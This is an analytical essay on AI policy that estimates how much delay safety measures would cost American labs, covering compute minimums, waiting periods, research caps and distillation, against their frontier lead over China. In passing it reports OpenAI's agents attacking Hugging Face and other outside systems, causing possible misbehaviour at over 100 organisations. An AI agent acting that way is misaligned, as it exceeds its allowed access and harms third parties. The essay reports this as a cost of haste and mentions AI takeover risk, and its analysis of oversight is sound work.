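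Companies would have to publish the code and results of this research, with some exceptions. Regulators would not have to decide which projects count as safety research, because a company that used the compute to improve its models would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. But a lab may keep its best methods out of experiments it has to publish, which would make the research less relevant to its newest models.

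Some safety research will also advance capabilities. The AI Futures Project assumes that reserving at least 25 per cent of compute for safety research would help capabilities as much as another 5 per cent of compute spent on capabilities directly. Its severe August plan leaves 5 per cent for capabilities R&D, so the effective capabilities share would be 10 per cent. In the table, the higher share cuts the delay from 17 months to 12.

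The delay a safety minimum causes by itself depends on where the compute comes from. Larsen and Dean's lab needs 21 percentage points of its compute to raise research that does not advance capabilities from 4 to 25 per cent. Taking them all from capabilities R&D would cut that share to 43 per cent and delay the endpoint by about two months. Taking them from customers would cause no delay, but customers get only 19 per cent of this lab's compute.

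Gan assumes that customers get 45 per cent of compute, which leaves more to divert. In this model, customers give up services worth about two months of their average use over the 18-month period, and the lab spends the freed compute on safety research, much of it early. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 per cent, this lowers it to 51 per cent without delaying any capability. The best rule Gan tested that also cuts capabilities research lowers it by less than one additional percentage point. The probabilities are assumptions, not forecasts, and the result depends on how quickly safety research produces results. If the model is even roughly right, labs could reduce the risk considerably by giving up revenue, and still keep their lead.

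A lab that serves few customers has less room to use that option. Gan cites one frontier lab's accounts for 2026, in which at least 73 per cent of compute spending did not go to serving paying customers. Gan finds that such a lab gives up less by taking extra safety compute from capabilities research than from customers. Each chip is worth more to the remaining customers when they have few chips, and a small cut to a large research budget delays progress only slightly.

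Under IFP's proposal, companies would move compute and staff away from automated AI research only after that research had crossed a risk threshold. A company below the threshold would lose no research speed, although someone would still have to pay for the measurements.

### A six-week delay that costs two or three days

Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei, the CEO, wanted the time to protect the model's weights (the trained parameters, which a thief could copy) and to improve its alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

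Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier work to alignment and other safety projects. It postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited the internal use of one model while testing continued.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland and his colleagues modelled the pause and found that it would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though they think this is a slight underestimate.

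Both descriptions can be right because they measure different things. Customers may well wait six weeks longer for the next Claude model. But pretraining is only one part of AI research, and smaller research projects continued during the delay, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*. Anthropic's researchers can still test ideas, improve older models and prepare better data.

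The January run can then use what they learned. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, they improve by about 23 per cent in six weeks. If the chips available for the largest run also grow 2.5-fold a year, the later run can have about 37 per cent more effective compute than the one planned for November. The model arrives later but is better, so it is close to the company's existing trend. The main loss is that researchers work without the new model's help for a few weeks.

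*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) calls this build-up of unused improvements a *software overhang*. Because of it, a lab loses little by delaying training, but the delay is also a weak way to slow dangerous capabilities. Progress may jump when training resumes, and a rival can steal the improvements in the meantime. To slow the frontier by six weeks, a lab would also have to slow the research that produces better algorithms.

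### What a waiting period costs

A waiting period slows AI research because it keeps a lab's best new model away from the people and AI systems building the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait for each model that advances the frontier, and Amodei has proposed a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. Lifland gives median delays for both.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
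|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The estimates have wide ranges, and they depend on the waiting period staying in force the whole time AI is taking over AI research. Lifland generously assumed that the longer wait would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in a model.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The agreement between the two calculations is some evidence that the arithmetic is right, but the forecasts are not independent, since both depend on the AI Futures Project's view of how fast AI will speed up its own development.

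A wait repeated for every new model adds little delay overall because, as Gould and Bostock explain, research carries on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumed that six more generations of Claude would lead to the critical level of capability. The total delay would reach 84 days only if all research stopped for 14 days after each one.

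In Gan's scenario, better models make research ten times as fast over 18 months, for a given amount of compute. If that gain came at a steady rate, researchers using a two-month-old model would work at about 77 per cent of the speed they could reach with the newest one. A waiting period slows a lab more when AI improves faster, and hardly at all without a rapid burst of progress. Häggström still thought 14 days absurdly inadequate.

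The AI Futures Project's August options included a much longer lag, which would let companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research. A compute cap would slow progress at once, while this lag would slow it less at first but more later, when models are more dangerous. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, elifland and romeo judged caps as good as lags or slightly better, and thought combining the two would be best if politics allowed it.

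How much the rule burdens customers depends on how lawmakers write it. *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026) proposes letting a company use a model to build its successor only after the public has been using it for at least 90 days. A company in a hurry to build the successor would have a reason to release the model sooner, and outsiders could find its faults during the wait. The company's researchers would still go 90 days without the model's help, but the company could sell access to it throughout. The rule would be harder to follow for a model that is too dangerous to release, because its developer could not use it for capabilities research either.

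### Whether care can save time

These estimates all compare a careful lab with one that runs at full speed and never has to stop. OpenAI's experience in 2026 suggests that this comparison is unfair. The company had to pause training after its agents attacked Hugging Face and other outside systems. It then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Parrack argues that if a steadier pace avoided setbacks like these, which delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, a lab might lose little or no speed overall and might even move faster than if it sprinted.

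A simple condition shows when this would be true. Let C be the delay that extra care causes in a year, D the delay from one serious failure, and k the number of such failures a year that the care prevents. Care saves time if:

C < k × D

If a failure delays a lab by two months and better oversight prevents one failure every two years, the lab can spend up to a month a year on oversight without losing time overall. There is little evidence on how often oversight prevents failures. OpenAI is a single company, and nobody can rerun its year at a slower pace to see which failures it would have avoided. Some might only have been delayed until the models were more capable.

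C and D also need to use the same measure of delay. After OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, customers did not wait long for a replacement, because GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. If research continued, the cancelled release may have delayed OpenAI's progress at the frontier by only days, just as Anthropic's six-week postponement delayed its own. Measuring an accident by how late the product is and a precaution by how much it delays frontier progress would make precautions look better than they are, and swapping the two measures would make them look worse.

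Parrack's argument is therefore most convincing for precautions that take a lab days, such as better tests and more secure places to run them. Avoiding a single pause in research could save that much time. The argument is much less convincing for a cap that delays the frontier by nine months or a year, since a lab would have to avoid several long stoppages to make up the time. Some of the savings would also go to people outside the lab. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations that its agents may have misbehaved on their systems, and no estimate of the American lead includes the time those organisations spend on repairs.

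## How the gap changes when the leader slows down

A six-month American slowdown would not necessarily shrink the frontier gap by six months. Chinese labs learn from American models and methods, so a slower American frontier might slow them down too. Let k be the share of the leader's delay that passes on to the follower. If L is the gap there would have been without the slowdown, and C is the leader's delay, both in months, then:

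new gap = L − C + k × C = L − (1 − k) × C

Suppose the gap is seven months and the United States delays by six months. If k is 0, China carries on as before and the gap falls to one month. If k is 0.5, China reaches each new level of capability three months later than it otherwise would, and the gap falls only to four months. If k were 1, the gap would stay at seven months however long the delay.

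In the LessWrong forum post *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argued that anyone planning a slowdown should ask what the gap would become, not what it is now. They divided Chinese capability into a homegrown part, which comes from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States. The second part includes smuggled chips, distillation, espionage, returning staff, bought training environments (simulated tasks on which models practise), and the help Chinese researchers get from American models.

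k could be small even if the American-derived part is large, because only help that improves as the American frontier advances contributes to k, such as better models to distil and new methods to copy. If American labs slowed their research, smugglers could still buy Nvidia chips and vendors could still sell training environments.

### The AI Futures Project's estimate

The AI Futures Project estimated that the United States leads China by four to eight months, but thought China would need a year to catch up if the United States halted. Catching up would take longer than the current lead because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered.

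These figures imply a value for k. If China needs T months to make the progress that would normally take it L months, its speed without American help is L/T of its usual speed, and:

k = 1 − L / T

When T is 12 months, k is 0.67 for a four-month lead, 0.5 for a six-month lead, and 0.33 for an eight-month lead.

The result depends heavily on which gap is used for L. It should be the forward-looking gap, which scaling01 put at 11 months for Mythos Preview. With L at 11, k is only 0.08, because China would have needed almost a year anyway. The lead would be longer than it looks, but a US slowdown would hardly slow China.

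China's delay would also come later than America's. A model can learn from any stronger model, so a Chinese lab seven months behind could keep distilling existing American models after the American labs slowed down. Its own delay would begin when the next American models arrived late. If k were 0.5 and the American delay three months, the gap might fall from seven months to four and then recover to five and a half. A government that judged the slowdown by its first few months could wrongly conclude that China did not depend on American progress at all.

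The effect on the gap also depends on the kind of slowdown. *America First*, an essay written after the release of Kimi K3, suggested that if Chinese progress follows public American models, American labs could slow the world's frontier without a treaty. It added that labs could release new capabilities more slowly without slowing their internal research nearly as much. Distillers would then have less to copy while the American labs' private lead grew. Patel's waiting period would do nearly the reverse. Chinese labs could distil a new model during the 90 days in which its developer could not use it to build a successor, so less of the American delay would pass on to China.

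### How much Chinese labs copy

American AI companies say Chinese labs have distilled their models on a large scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The company argued that distillation lets a competitor acquire abilities in a fraction of the time needed to develop them independently.

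By September, Anthropic had accused seven Chinese labs of distilling Claude. One campaign, which it linked to Alibaba, involved 151 million exchanges between May and July and targeted records of Claude's reasoning, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). Labs reached Claude through proxy services that opened thousands of accounts under false names. Some bought transcripts from resellers, who had saved customers' conversations without telling them. Others passed their own users' requests to Claude and kept the answers as training data.

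The number of exchanges does not measure how much they improved the Chinese models. A lab could discard most of the answers, or learn a great deal from a few difficult ones. The accusations also come from a company whose competitors would suffer if the government acted on the claims. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the full report behind the September accusations, mentions only one distillation case that involved its strongest model classes, Fable and Mythos. Older Claude models can still be useful for distillation, but most of the distillers were apparently not copying the most advanced models.

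The evidence about Kimi K3 is weaker still. American officials accused Moonshot of stealing intellectual property, but AI researchers replied that nobody had produced evidence that the model was distilled (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Some of them pointed to Moonshot's own technical innovations. Even OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who had an obvious interest in the accusation, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*). *America First* argues that Kimi K3 borrows something from American models, but describes its own case as speculative and calls for measuring what proportion of each foreign release derives from public American capabilities. No such measurement exists, so any value of k is partly a guess.

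The autumn's restrictions could provide better evidence. If Chinese labs depend heavily on distillation, their progress should slow when American companies cut off their access. The reported delays to Chinese flagship models fit this prediction, but the United States restricted overseas chips at about the same time. The two effects are hard to separate, because a lab also needs chips to train on the answers it collects.

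The scores available so far do not show a slowdown. On LessWrong, Abu Baker (2026) argued in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* that American labs could safely slow down for a month, and a reader replied with Epoch AI's score for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model scored 162 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) when Moonshot released it on 23 October. An American model had first exceeded that score on 23 April, so the gap on release day was six months, up from 4.4 months for Kimi K3.

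Moonshot had nevertheless gained 4.7 points in 99 days. That is about 17 points a year, faster than the American frontier's average of 14 since late 2024. The gap grew because American labs had covered the same 4.7 points in seven weeks that spring. Each score could be off by two points or more, so Moonshot's true rate might be well above or below 17. Moonshot had probably collected much of its training data before the restrictions took hold, so the next generation of Chinese models will be a better test of their effect.

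### What happens if the copying stops

The United States could lengthen its lead by cutting off distillation and illicit access to chips. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a May policy paper, estimated that doing both might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It cited a former ByteDance researcher who described distillation as a shortcut that saves Chinese labs from building their own data pipelines. Anthropic campaigns for tighter controls, but the lower end of its estimate is plausible, because in the simple growth model a Chinese lab with 1/3.5 of its rival's compute would trail by 16 months if it had to discover everything for itself.

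However, a lab that learned nothing from American labs would not slow down when they did. Cutting off copying therefore raises L but lowers k. The table compares today's gap of about seven months and a k of 0.5 to a 12-month gap and no copying.

| American delay in months | Gap with copying | Gap without copying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 12 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 9 |
| 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 12 | 1 | 0 |

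In this example, cutting off copying leaves the United States further ahead for any delay shorter than ten months. But nobody can count on both a 12-month lead and a k of 0.5, because the long lead exists only if China has stopped learning from American labs. The lead would also take time to grow, since Chinese labs would keep what they had already learned.

### Theft, and time to prevent it

Stealing a model's weights could erase months of lead in a day. Parrack called the American lead "functionally illusory" if China could take most of it overnight and, citing a 2024 RAND report, said that frontier labs were not on track to protect themselves against a state. The labs would probably need outside help to do so.

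Two years later, in August 2026, the AI Futures Project judged that American companies were still far from secure against a national government. The think tank IFP recommended that defence and intelligence agencies, CAISI and federally funded research centres agree on guidelines for protecting model weights and test them in a government facility, which suggests that no accepted standard yet existed.

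The security startup Hacktron also broke into OpenAI's systems in July by taking over two employee accounts, according to *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026). A news report that Harjas cites says the hackers reached the company's internal code and proposed a harmless change to prove it. Access to code doesn't prove that hackers could copy the weights, which are much larger files, but code can reveal the methods that give a lab its lead. A state intelligence service would have more time, money and skill than a startup.

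A stolen model gives the thief a higher level of capability but not the victim's chips. In *AI 2027*, the theft of a model called Agent-2 helps cut China's lag from about six months to two, but the Chinese project then progresses more slowly because it lacks compute. Harjas worries about the later theft of a model that can do AI research by itself. Such a model would also speed up the thief's research, although China could run fewer copies of it than the United States.

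Parrack answers that a slower pace gives labs time to improve their security. This could be worth the delay if theft is likely enough. Suppose the lead is seven months, a theft would reduce it to zero, and a six-month slowdown for security work would prevent the theft. If p is the chance of theft at full speed, the expected lead without the slowdown is (1 − p) × 7 months. With k at 0.5, the slowdown leaves a lead of four months, which is larger than the expected lead without it if p is above 43 per cent. With k at 0, the slowdown leaves one month, so p would have to be above 86 per cent.

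Real security work would only reduce the chance of theft, so the true thresholds would be higher. Labs would also have to use the slowdown to improve security. The AI Futures Project thought that slowing capabilities while rushing to improve security could give the United States a larger lead by the time AI surpasses people. If labs slowed down without improving security, their models would be weaker, but thieves would have longer to steal them.

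### When AI speeds up research

Recursive self-improvement increases the progress lost to each month of delay. At 14 ECI points a year, a month of delay loses about 1.2 points. If AI doubled the pace to 28 points a year, a month would lose 2.3 points, and a six-month lead would be 14 points instead of seven.

The delay would not necessarily cause the leader to lose any of its existing lead. Suppose American labs gain 28 points a year, Chinese labs gain 14, and the Americans start seven points ahead. After a year the Americans would be 21 points ahead, and China would need 18 months to gain that many points. If the Americans slowed to 14 points a year, they would still be seven points ahead after the year. They would have given up the chance to widen their lead, which matters a great deal to a government that wants to dominate but much less to one that only wants to stay ahead.

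Amodei dated the acceleration in AI to about the summer of 2026, but its size is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR based its estimate of a doubled pace at Anthropic on 11 weeks of study and interviews with about 15 employees. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from other labs.

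The 1.4 figure may be the better guide to the frontier gap, because several American labs set the frontier. A 1.4-fold acceleration would raise a month's progress from 1.2 ECI points to 1.6. IFP noted that, as of August, Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration, although Anthropic's own data did. METR saw Anthropic's results for both public and unreleased models, so part of the difference may come from the models outsiders could not test.

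The pace could still rise. Mowshowitz (2026) emphasised in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. But much of METR's evidence concerned tasks with clear right answers, and AI may speed up the messier parts of research less.

In the essay *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"), the Chinese AI entrepreneur Qi (2026) gave self-improvement as a possible reason American models pulled ahead in the autumn, alongside chip limits and barriers to distillation. Every improvement in American models used to give Chinese labs a better model to learn from. Now American companies use their best models to speed up their own research and try to stop competitors from learning from those models. A roughly constant lag could therefore turn into a lasting difference in research speed.

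The argument is plausible, but the timing doesn't fit it well. In March and April, before the acceleration that Amodei described, American labs made the gains that put Kimi K3.1 Pro six months behind. METR's faster period does begin earlier, in October 2025, but METR thought factors other than AI assistance probably mattered more in late 2025. Self-improvement may have contributed to the gap, but so far no evidence separates its effect from those of better security, fewer Chinese chips and ordinary release dates. Qi acknowledged that nobody has yet shown that the difference in speed will last.

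Chinese labs can get some of the same speedup because, according to *2028*, they use American models as tools for their own research. A Chinese engineer with access to the newest Claude gets some of the same help as an American engineer, and would get less if Anthropic released the next Claude late or blocked the account. An American delay can also slow China this way, even if no Chinese model trains on Claude's answers.

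A compute lead becomes more valuable as AI takes over research, which partly offsets the greater harm from delay. An American lab with twice a Chinese lab's research compute might eventually work up to twice as fast as the Chinese lab, instead of 1.4 times as fast. It could then give up a large share of its research compute and still extend its lead.

The offset depends on the leader's models staying at least as good as its rival's. If a slowdown let China develop AI researchers twice as productive as the American ones, that advantage would cancel out a twofold American lead in compute. The United States would also have to keep its lead in chips for as long as it planned to go slowly.

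### Losing the compute lead

Parrack lists three ways the argument could fail: export controls might break down, China might pool its compute while the United States could not, and the United States might lose its lead by accident.

A change in export policy could reduce the lead much more than most safety rules would. Suppose American companies started with 16 million H100-equivalents and Chinese companies with 1.8 million, and that of the 23 million Nvidia is expected to make in 2026, American companies got 14 million and Chinese companies got seven million. The American lead in installed compute would fall from about nine to one to 3.4 to one in a year. By the training formula, that would shorten the lead by four to six months, compared with one to four days for the safety rules that Alexander considered in Astral Codex Ten. This supports his view that export policy matters far more than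 those rules, but a severe cap on research could shorten the lead as much as losing the chips would.

Tighter controls could widen the gap instead. By the same formula, ending all Chinese rentals of overseas chips would add two or three months to the US lead, enough to make up for a short delay. Huawei is unlikely to replace the lost chips quickly.

American policy is less predictable. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, compared a future in which the United States treats its controls as something to trade with China with one in which it enforces them firmly. Rhodium thought a middle path was more likely than either. If the government slowed its own labs and then relaxed the controls in a trade deal, both steps would reduce its lead.

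Parrack's figures suggest a reply to the worry about pooling. If China put half its national compute into research, each leading American lab could match that with what Parrack calls a small fraction of its own compute. The fraction depends on the lab's size. If the United States has nine units of compute and China has one, a lab with 15 per cent of American compute has 1.35 units. It would need 0.5 units, or 37 per cent of its total, to match half of China's compute.

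A moderate slowdown would be possible on those terms. Larsen and Dean's hypothetical lab uses 64 per cent of its compute for capabilities R&D, so it could give up more than two fifths of that and still match the pooled Chinese effort. Capping capabilities R&D at 15 per cent of the lab's compute would leave it with about 0.2 units, well behind. Three labs under that cap would have 0.6 units between them, slightly more than China, but this would put them ahead only if they shared their results instead of repeating each other's work.

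The United States could lose its lead by accident if it learns too late that China is catching up. The AI Futures Project answers that American labs can speed up again if Chinese dominance becomes imminent. A lab under a compute cap still has its chips and could return them to research quickly. But if American labs halted and k were 0.5, the gap would close by half a month every month, and a government that noticed the change six months late would already have lost three months of its lead.

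Changes in the gap could become harder to notice. According to *2028*, Chinese labs increasingly keep their best models private, so outsiders cannot always download and test them. IFP wants American intelligence agencies to collect and analyse more information on foreign AI development, which would help whether or not the United States slows down.

Parrack's fallback is that the United States could run more AI systems than China. That advantage would offer much less protection if China moved ahead and its better models began to speed up its research. China's lead would then grow with every month the United States took to respond.

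## How large an oversight cost the lead could cover

The earlier estimates can be combined into a rough budget for oversight. The result is an illustration, not a forecast, because some of the inputs are partly guesses. As before, L is the frontier gap in months and k is the share of an American delay that passes on to China. Only the rest of the delay shrinks the gap, so with a reserve of r months, the longest delay the United States can afford is:

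affordable delay = (L − r) / (1 − k)

With a seven-month lead over China and three of those months held in reserve, the United States could accept a four-month delay if China carried on as before. If China were delayed by half as much as the United States, the United States could accept an eight-month delay.

| Frontier gap in months | Affordable delay if k = 0 | Affordable delay if k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
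| 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 7 | 4 | 8 |
| 12 | 9 | 18 |

The reserve makes the result very sensitive to the size of the gap. A 12-month gap is three times as long as a four-month gap, but it covers nine times the delay. Even a fairly narrow estimate of the gap therefore gives a wide range of delays the lead could cover. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency, put the American lead at six to nine months, which would cover a delay of three to six months if k were 0.

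The 18 months in the last row are probably unachievable, because a 12-month lead would require ending the copying that makes k large. Nine months is more realistic for a lead of that length.

If China would need T months to catch up after an American halt, then 1 − k equals L/T, and the formula becomes:

affordable delay = T × (1 − r / L)

The AI Futures Project estimates T at 12 months. With that value and a three-month reserve, a seven-month gap covers a delay of about seven months, and a four-month gap covers three. The project's conclusion that a purely American slowdown could buy "at most a year or so" corresponds to a reserve of zero, in which case the United States would use its whole lead and end up level with China.

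### Choosing the reserve

Each extra month of reserve shortens the delay the lead can cover by one month if k is 0 and by two months if k is 0.5. The reserve therefore matters about as much as the gap, but nobody can simply measure it, because it depends partly on how wrong the estimate of the gap could be and partly on how far ahead a government wants to be at the end.

Past measurements of the gap give a starting point for estimating the first part. Kimi K3's score is uncertain enough that its true lag could have been about 1.6 months shorter than the central estimate. Its release also cut the measured gap by 2.7 months in a day. If these two errors are independent, they combine to about three months (the square root of 1.6² + 2.7²), which is the reserve in the table.

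A three-month reserve is too large for a four-month gap, which is roughly the gap on the day a strong Chinese model comes out. The lead has already dropped by then, so the reserve only has to cover measurement error. A reserve of 1.6 months would leave 2.4 months for oversight instead of one. For a 12-month gap, three months may be too small a reserve. Nobody has yet observed a stable lead of that length, so the gap is a forecast, and forecasts can be further off than measurements.

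A government also needs time to notice that China is catching up and to respond. Suppose this takes three months and China does not slow down. If the United States had completely halted its labs' research, it would lose three more months of its lead before it responded. If it had only halved their research compute, it would lose about 0.9 months. A gentler slowdown therefore requires keeping less of the lead in reserve, even if it causes the same total delay.

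The AI Futures Project suggested adjusting the slowdown as evidence arrives. The government would set a risk limit that the United States could meet alone, relax it if China accelerated, and reciprocate if China adopted similar rules. This would justify a smaller reserve if the evidence arrived in time. A reserve of a few months would not protect against the theft of a finished model.

How far ahead to finish is a political choice. In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei discussed using six months of a two-year lead for safety, which implies keeping the other 18 months in reserve. With that reserve, a seven-month lead could not cover any delay. If he meant that a quarter of any lead could go to safety, a seven-month lead would cover a delay of about seven weeks, or twice that if the delay also slowed China by half as much.

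Anthropic's *2028* gives a safety reason for keeping some of the lead. When the United States and China are nearly level in AI, companies feel more pressure to release models without proper testing, and governments become more reluctant to require it. A slowdown that ended in a tie could therefore undo some of the oversight it had made possible. *2028* also reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In a CAISI test, a version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 per cent for American models.

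Parrack's fallback of running more AI systems than China is a reason to keep a smaller reserve. But it would offer much less protection if China moved ahead, so it is a better argument for finishing with a short lead than with none.

### A fixed overhead on training

Some oversight makes each training run more expensive without slowing the rest of a lab's research. Suppose it adds a fraction t to the cost, and the lab accepts a smaller run instead of spending more. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, the delay is:

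delay in months = 12 × ln(1 + t) / ln g

The table covers the growth rates that Alexander's conversion implies (3.2 to 10) and the measured ones (6 to 15). Its last column gives the overhead that would use up a four-month budget.

| Annual growth in effective compute | Delay from a 2% overhead | Delay from doubling the cost | Overhead that costs four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2-fold | 6 days | 7.1 months | 47% |
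| 6-fold | 4 days | 4.6 months | 82% |
| 10-fold | 3 days | 3.6 months | 115% |
| 15-fold | 3 days | 3.1 months | 147% |

On Alexander's assumptions, four months would therefore cover an overhead of roughly 50 to 115 per cent. The measured growth rates raise this to about 80 to 150 per cent. When effective compute grows faster, the lab needs fewer months to make up for a given overhead.

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander expressed the same cost as a change in the compute ratio. If America can train a model ten times as large as China's best, a 2 per cent overhead reduces the ratio to about 9.8. This shortens the lead by three to six days, or 3 to 5 per cent of a four-month budget. The real overhead could be 20 times his estimate and still fit within that budget.

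Alexander also considered being wrong by a factor of ten and facing ten such rules, each adding 10 per cent. He accepted that such costs might tip a close race, but did not work out the effect. If each rule added 10 per cent of the original training cost, the ten together would double it, a tenfold lead would become fivefold, and the delay would be 3.6 to 7.1 months on his assumptions. If the increases compounded, training would cost 2.6 times as much and the delay would be five to ten months. Either delay would use up most or all of the budget. His conclusion holds for the laws he discussed, but not for every set of rules that look cheap individually.

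### A cut in research compute

Moving chips out of capabilities R&D causes a delay that grows over time, because the lab makes less progress each month than it otherwise would. If research speed grows with compute to the power of 0.51, as Parrack's figures imply, a lab that halves its R&D compute keeps 70 per cent of its speed. In a year it makes the progress that would have taken about 8.4 months at its former speed, so it loses about 3.6 months.

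What happens to the gap also depends on how fast China moves. Let s be the speed of the American labs after the cut and v the speed of the Chinese labs, both as fractions of the American labs' former speed. Then:

change in the gap per year, in months = 12 × (s − v)

| Chinese speed after American labs halve their R&D compute | v | Change in the gap per year |
|---|---|---|
| The Americans' former speed | 1 | −3.6 months |
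| Half depends on American progress and slows with it | 0.85 | −1.8 months |
| Half the Americans' former speed | 0.5 | +2.4 months |

A four-month budget lasts about 13 months in the first case and a little over two years in the second. In the third, the United States could keep the cut in place indefinitely and still extend its lead, though more slowly than the six months a year it would gain without the cut.

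Parrack's argument relies on something like the third case, since the American lab works 1.9 times as fast as its Chinese rival. The rival's speed is therefore 0.53 of the American lab's. If the American lab kept only twice the Chinese lab's R&D compute, it would slow to 0.75 of its original speed and still gain 2.7 months on its rival each year.

The difference in speed could be even larger, judging by some companies' spending. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (the company behind Z.ai) combined. By the same formula, a lab with a tenth of Anthropic's compute would work at less than a third of its speed. If it worked alone, it would fall about eight months further behind each year.

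Chinese labs have not fallen steadily further behind American labs. Their average speed must therefore have been close to 1, the full speed at which American labs were running, most likely because Chinese labs learn so much from American models and ideas.

A speed of 0.5 may therefore be a fair guess for China if it lost that help, but it does not describe China today. Until the United States stops most of the copying, the middle row of the table is a better guide than the last one. If Chinese labs turn out to need American help less than most estimates suggest, the first row is the better guide.

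How fast China could advance without American help is the most important unknown in the calculation, and the main point of dispute about a long slowdown. Nobody has observed it, because American labs have never slowed down for long. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that a country slowing down does not control the labs trailing it, so no one can say in advance how much the leader can slow down without being overtaken.

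The delay caused by a cut in research compute may eventually stop growing. If a lab's research compute would normally grow 2.5-fold a year, a lab restricted to half of it reaches any planned amount about nine months late. In a model where progress depends on compute, the total delay then levels off at about nine months. In Gan's model, where research capacity doubles every year at a constant share of compute, it levels off at six months. If half of the delay passed on to China, a six-month delay would shrink the gap by three months, which fits a four-month budget however long the cut lasts. A nine-month delay would shrink it by 4.5 months, slightly over that budget.

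Restricting the growth of compute would use up more of the lead than restricting the share that goes to research. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* measures progress by the length of the tasks AI systems can complete. In its model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of that length. A country that halved its compute growth would lose another six months of progress every year, so its total loss would keep growing. The paper calls its main assumption contestable because the assumption rules out runaway progress driven by software improvements alone.

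### Existing laws and current proposals

The next table compares the main proposals with four possible budgets, all of which include a three-month reserve. The delays are estimates from the section on costs and are for late milestones, such as AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Delay in months | Gap 4, k = 0 (budget 1) | Gap 7, k = 0 (budget 4) | Gap 7, k = 0.5 (budget 8) | Gap 12, k = 0 (budget 9) |
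|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present safety laws | 0.1 to 0.2 | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| 14-day waiting period | 0.9 to 1.2 | Borderline | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| 60 to 90-day waiting period | 3.5 to 5 | Too long | Borderline | Fits | Fits |
| 15% cap on capabilities R&D | 9 to 12 | Too long | Too long | Slightly too long | Borderline |
| Slowdown of several years | 24 or more | Too long | Too long | Too long | Too long |

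Present laws fit every budget, even if compliance slows research by nine days a year, as in the earlier comparison with Facebook's lawyers.

The 60- to 90-day waiting period is the first proposal for which the assumptions matter much. With a seven-month gap and no pass-through, the budget is four months, which covers only the lower part of the estimated range. Gould and Bostock estimate a delay of 126 days for a 60-day wait, almost exactly that budget. If a fifth of the delay passed on to China, the budget would rise to five months, enough for the whole range. Lifland estimates that only about two months of the delay would come before AI research is fully automated, so a government could also reconsider partway through.

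The 15 per cent cap needs more favourable conditions. With a seven-month gap and the same reserve, 56 per cent of a nine-month delay would have to pass on to China, or 67 per cent of a 12-month one. The AI Futures Project's estimate of the time China needs to catch up implies that only about 42 per cent would pass on with a gap of that length, so a 12-month delay would use up the whole lead. Larsen and Dean thought a year's delay was most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and wanted governments to use the time to set up something more lasting.

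Gan assumes that a similar delay is acceptable. In Gan's model, a regulator may delay no milestone by more than 12 months, which represents the risk that a rival could overtake the lab at any level of capability. With a seven-month gap and a three-month reserve, that limit would be right only if two thirds of the delay passed on to the rival. Applying the limit at every milestone is useful because a policy could cause an acceptable delay by the end and still let a rival reach some dangerous capability first along the way.

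Safety research that takes its compute from customers would use none of the budget. Even if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, Gan estimates that the extra safety research would lower it to 14 per cent.

Even a much longer lead would not cover a slowdown of several years. A 24-month lead with three months held in reserve covers a 21-month slowdown if the slowdown does not also delay the rival. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a scenario in which countries delay superintelligence until 2040 through an agreement, backed by the threat of destroying each other's compute, rather than through an American lead. The lead is deliberately given up in that scenario, as AI research becomes public and dozens of companies around the world catch up to the frontier.

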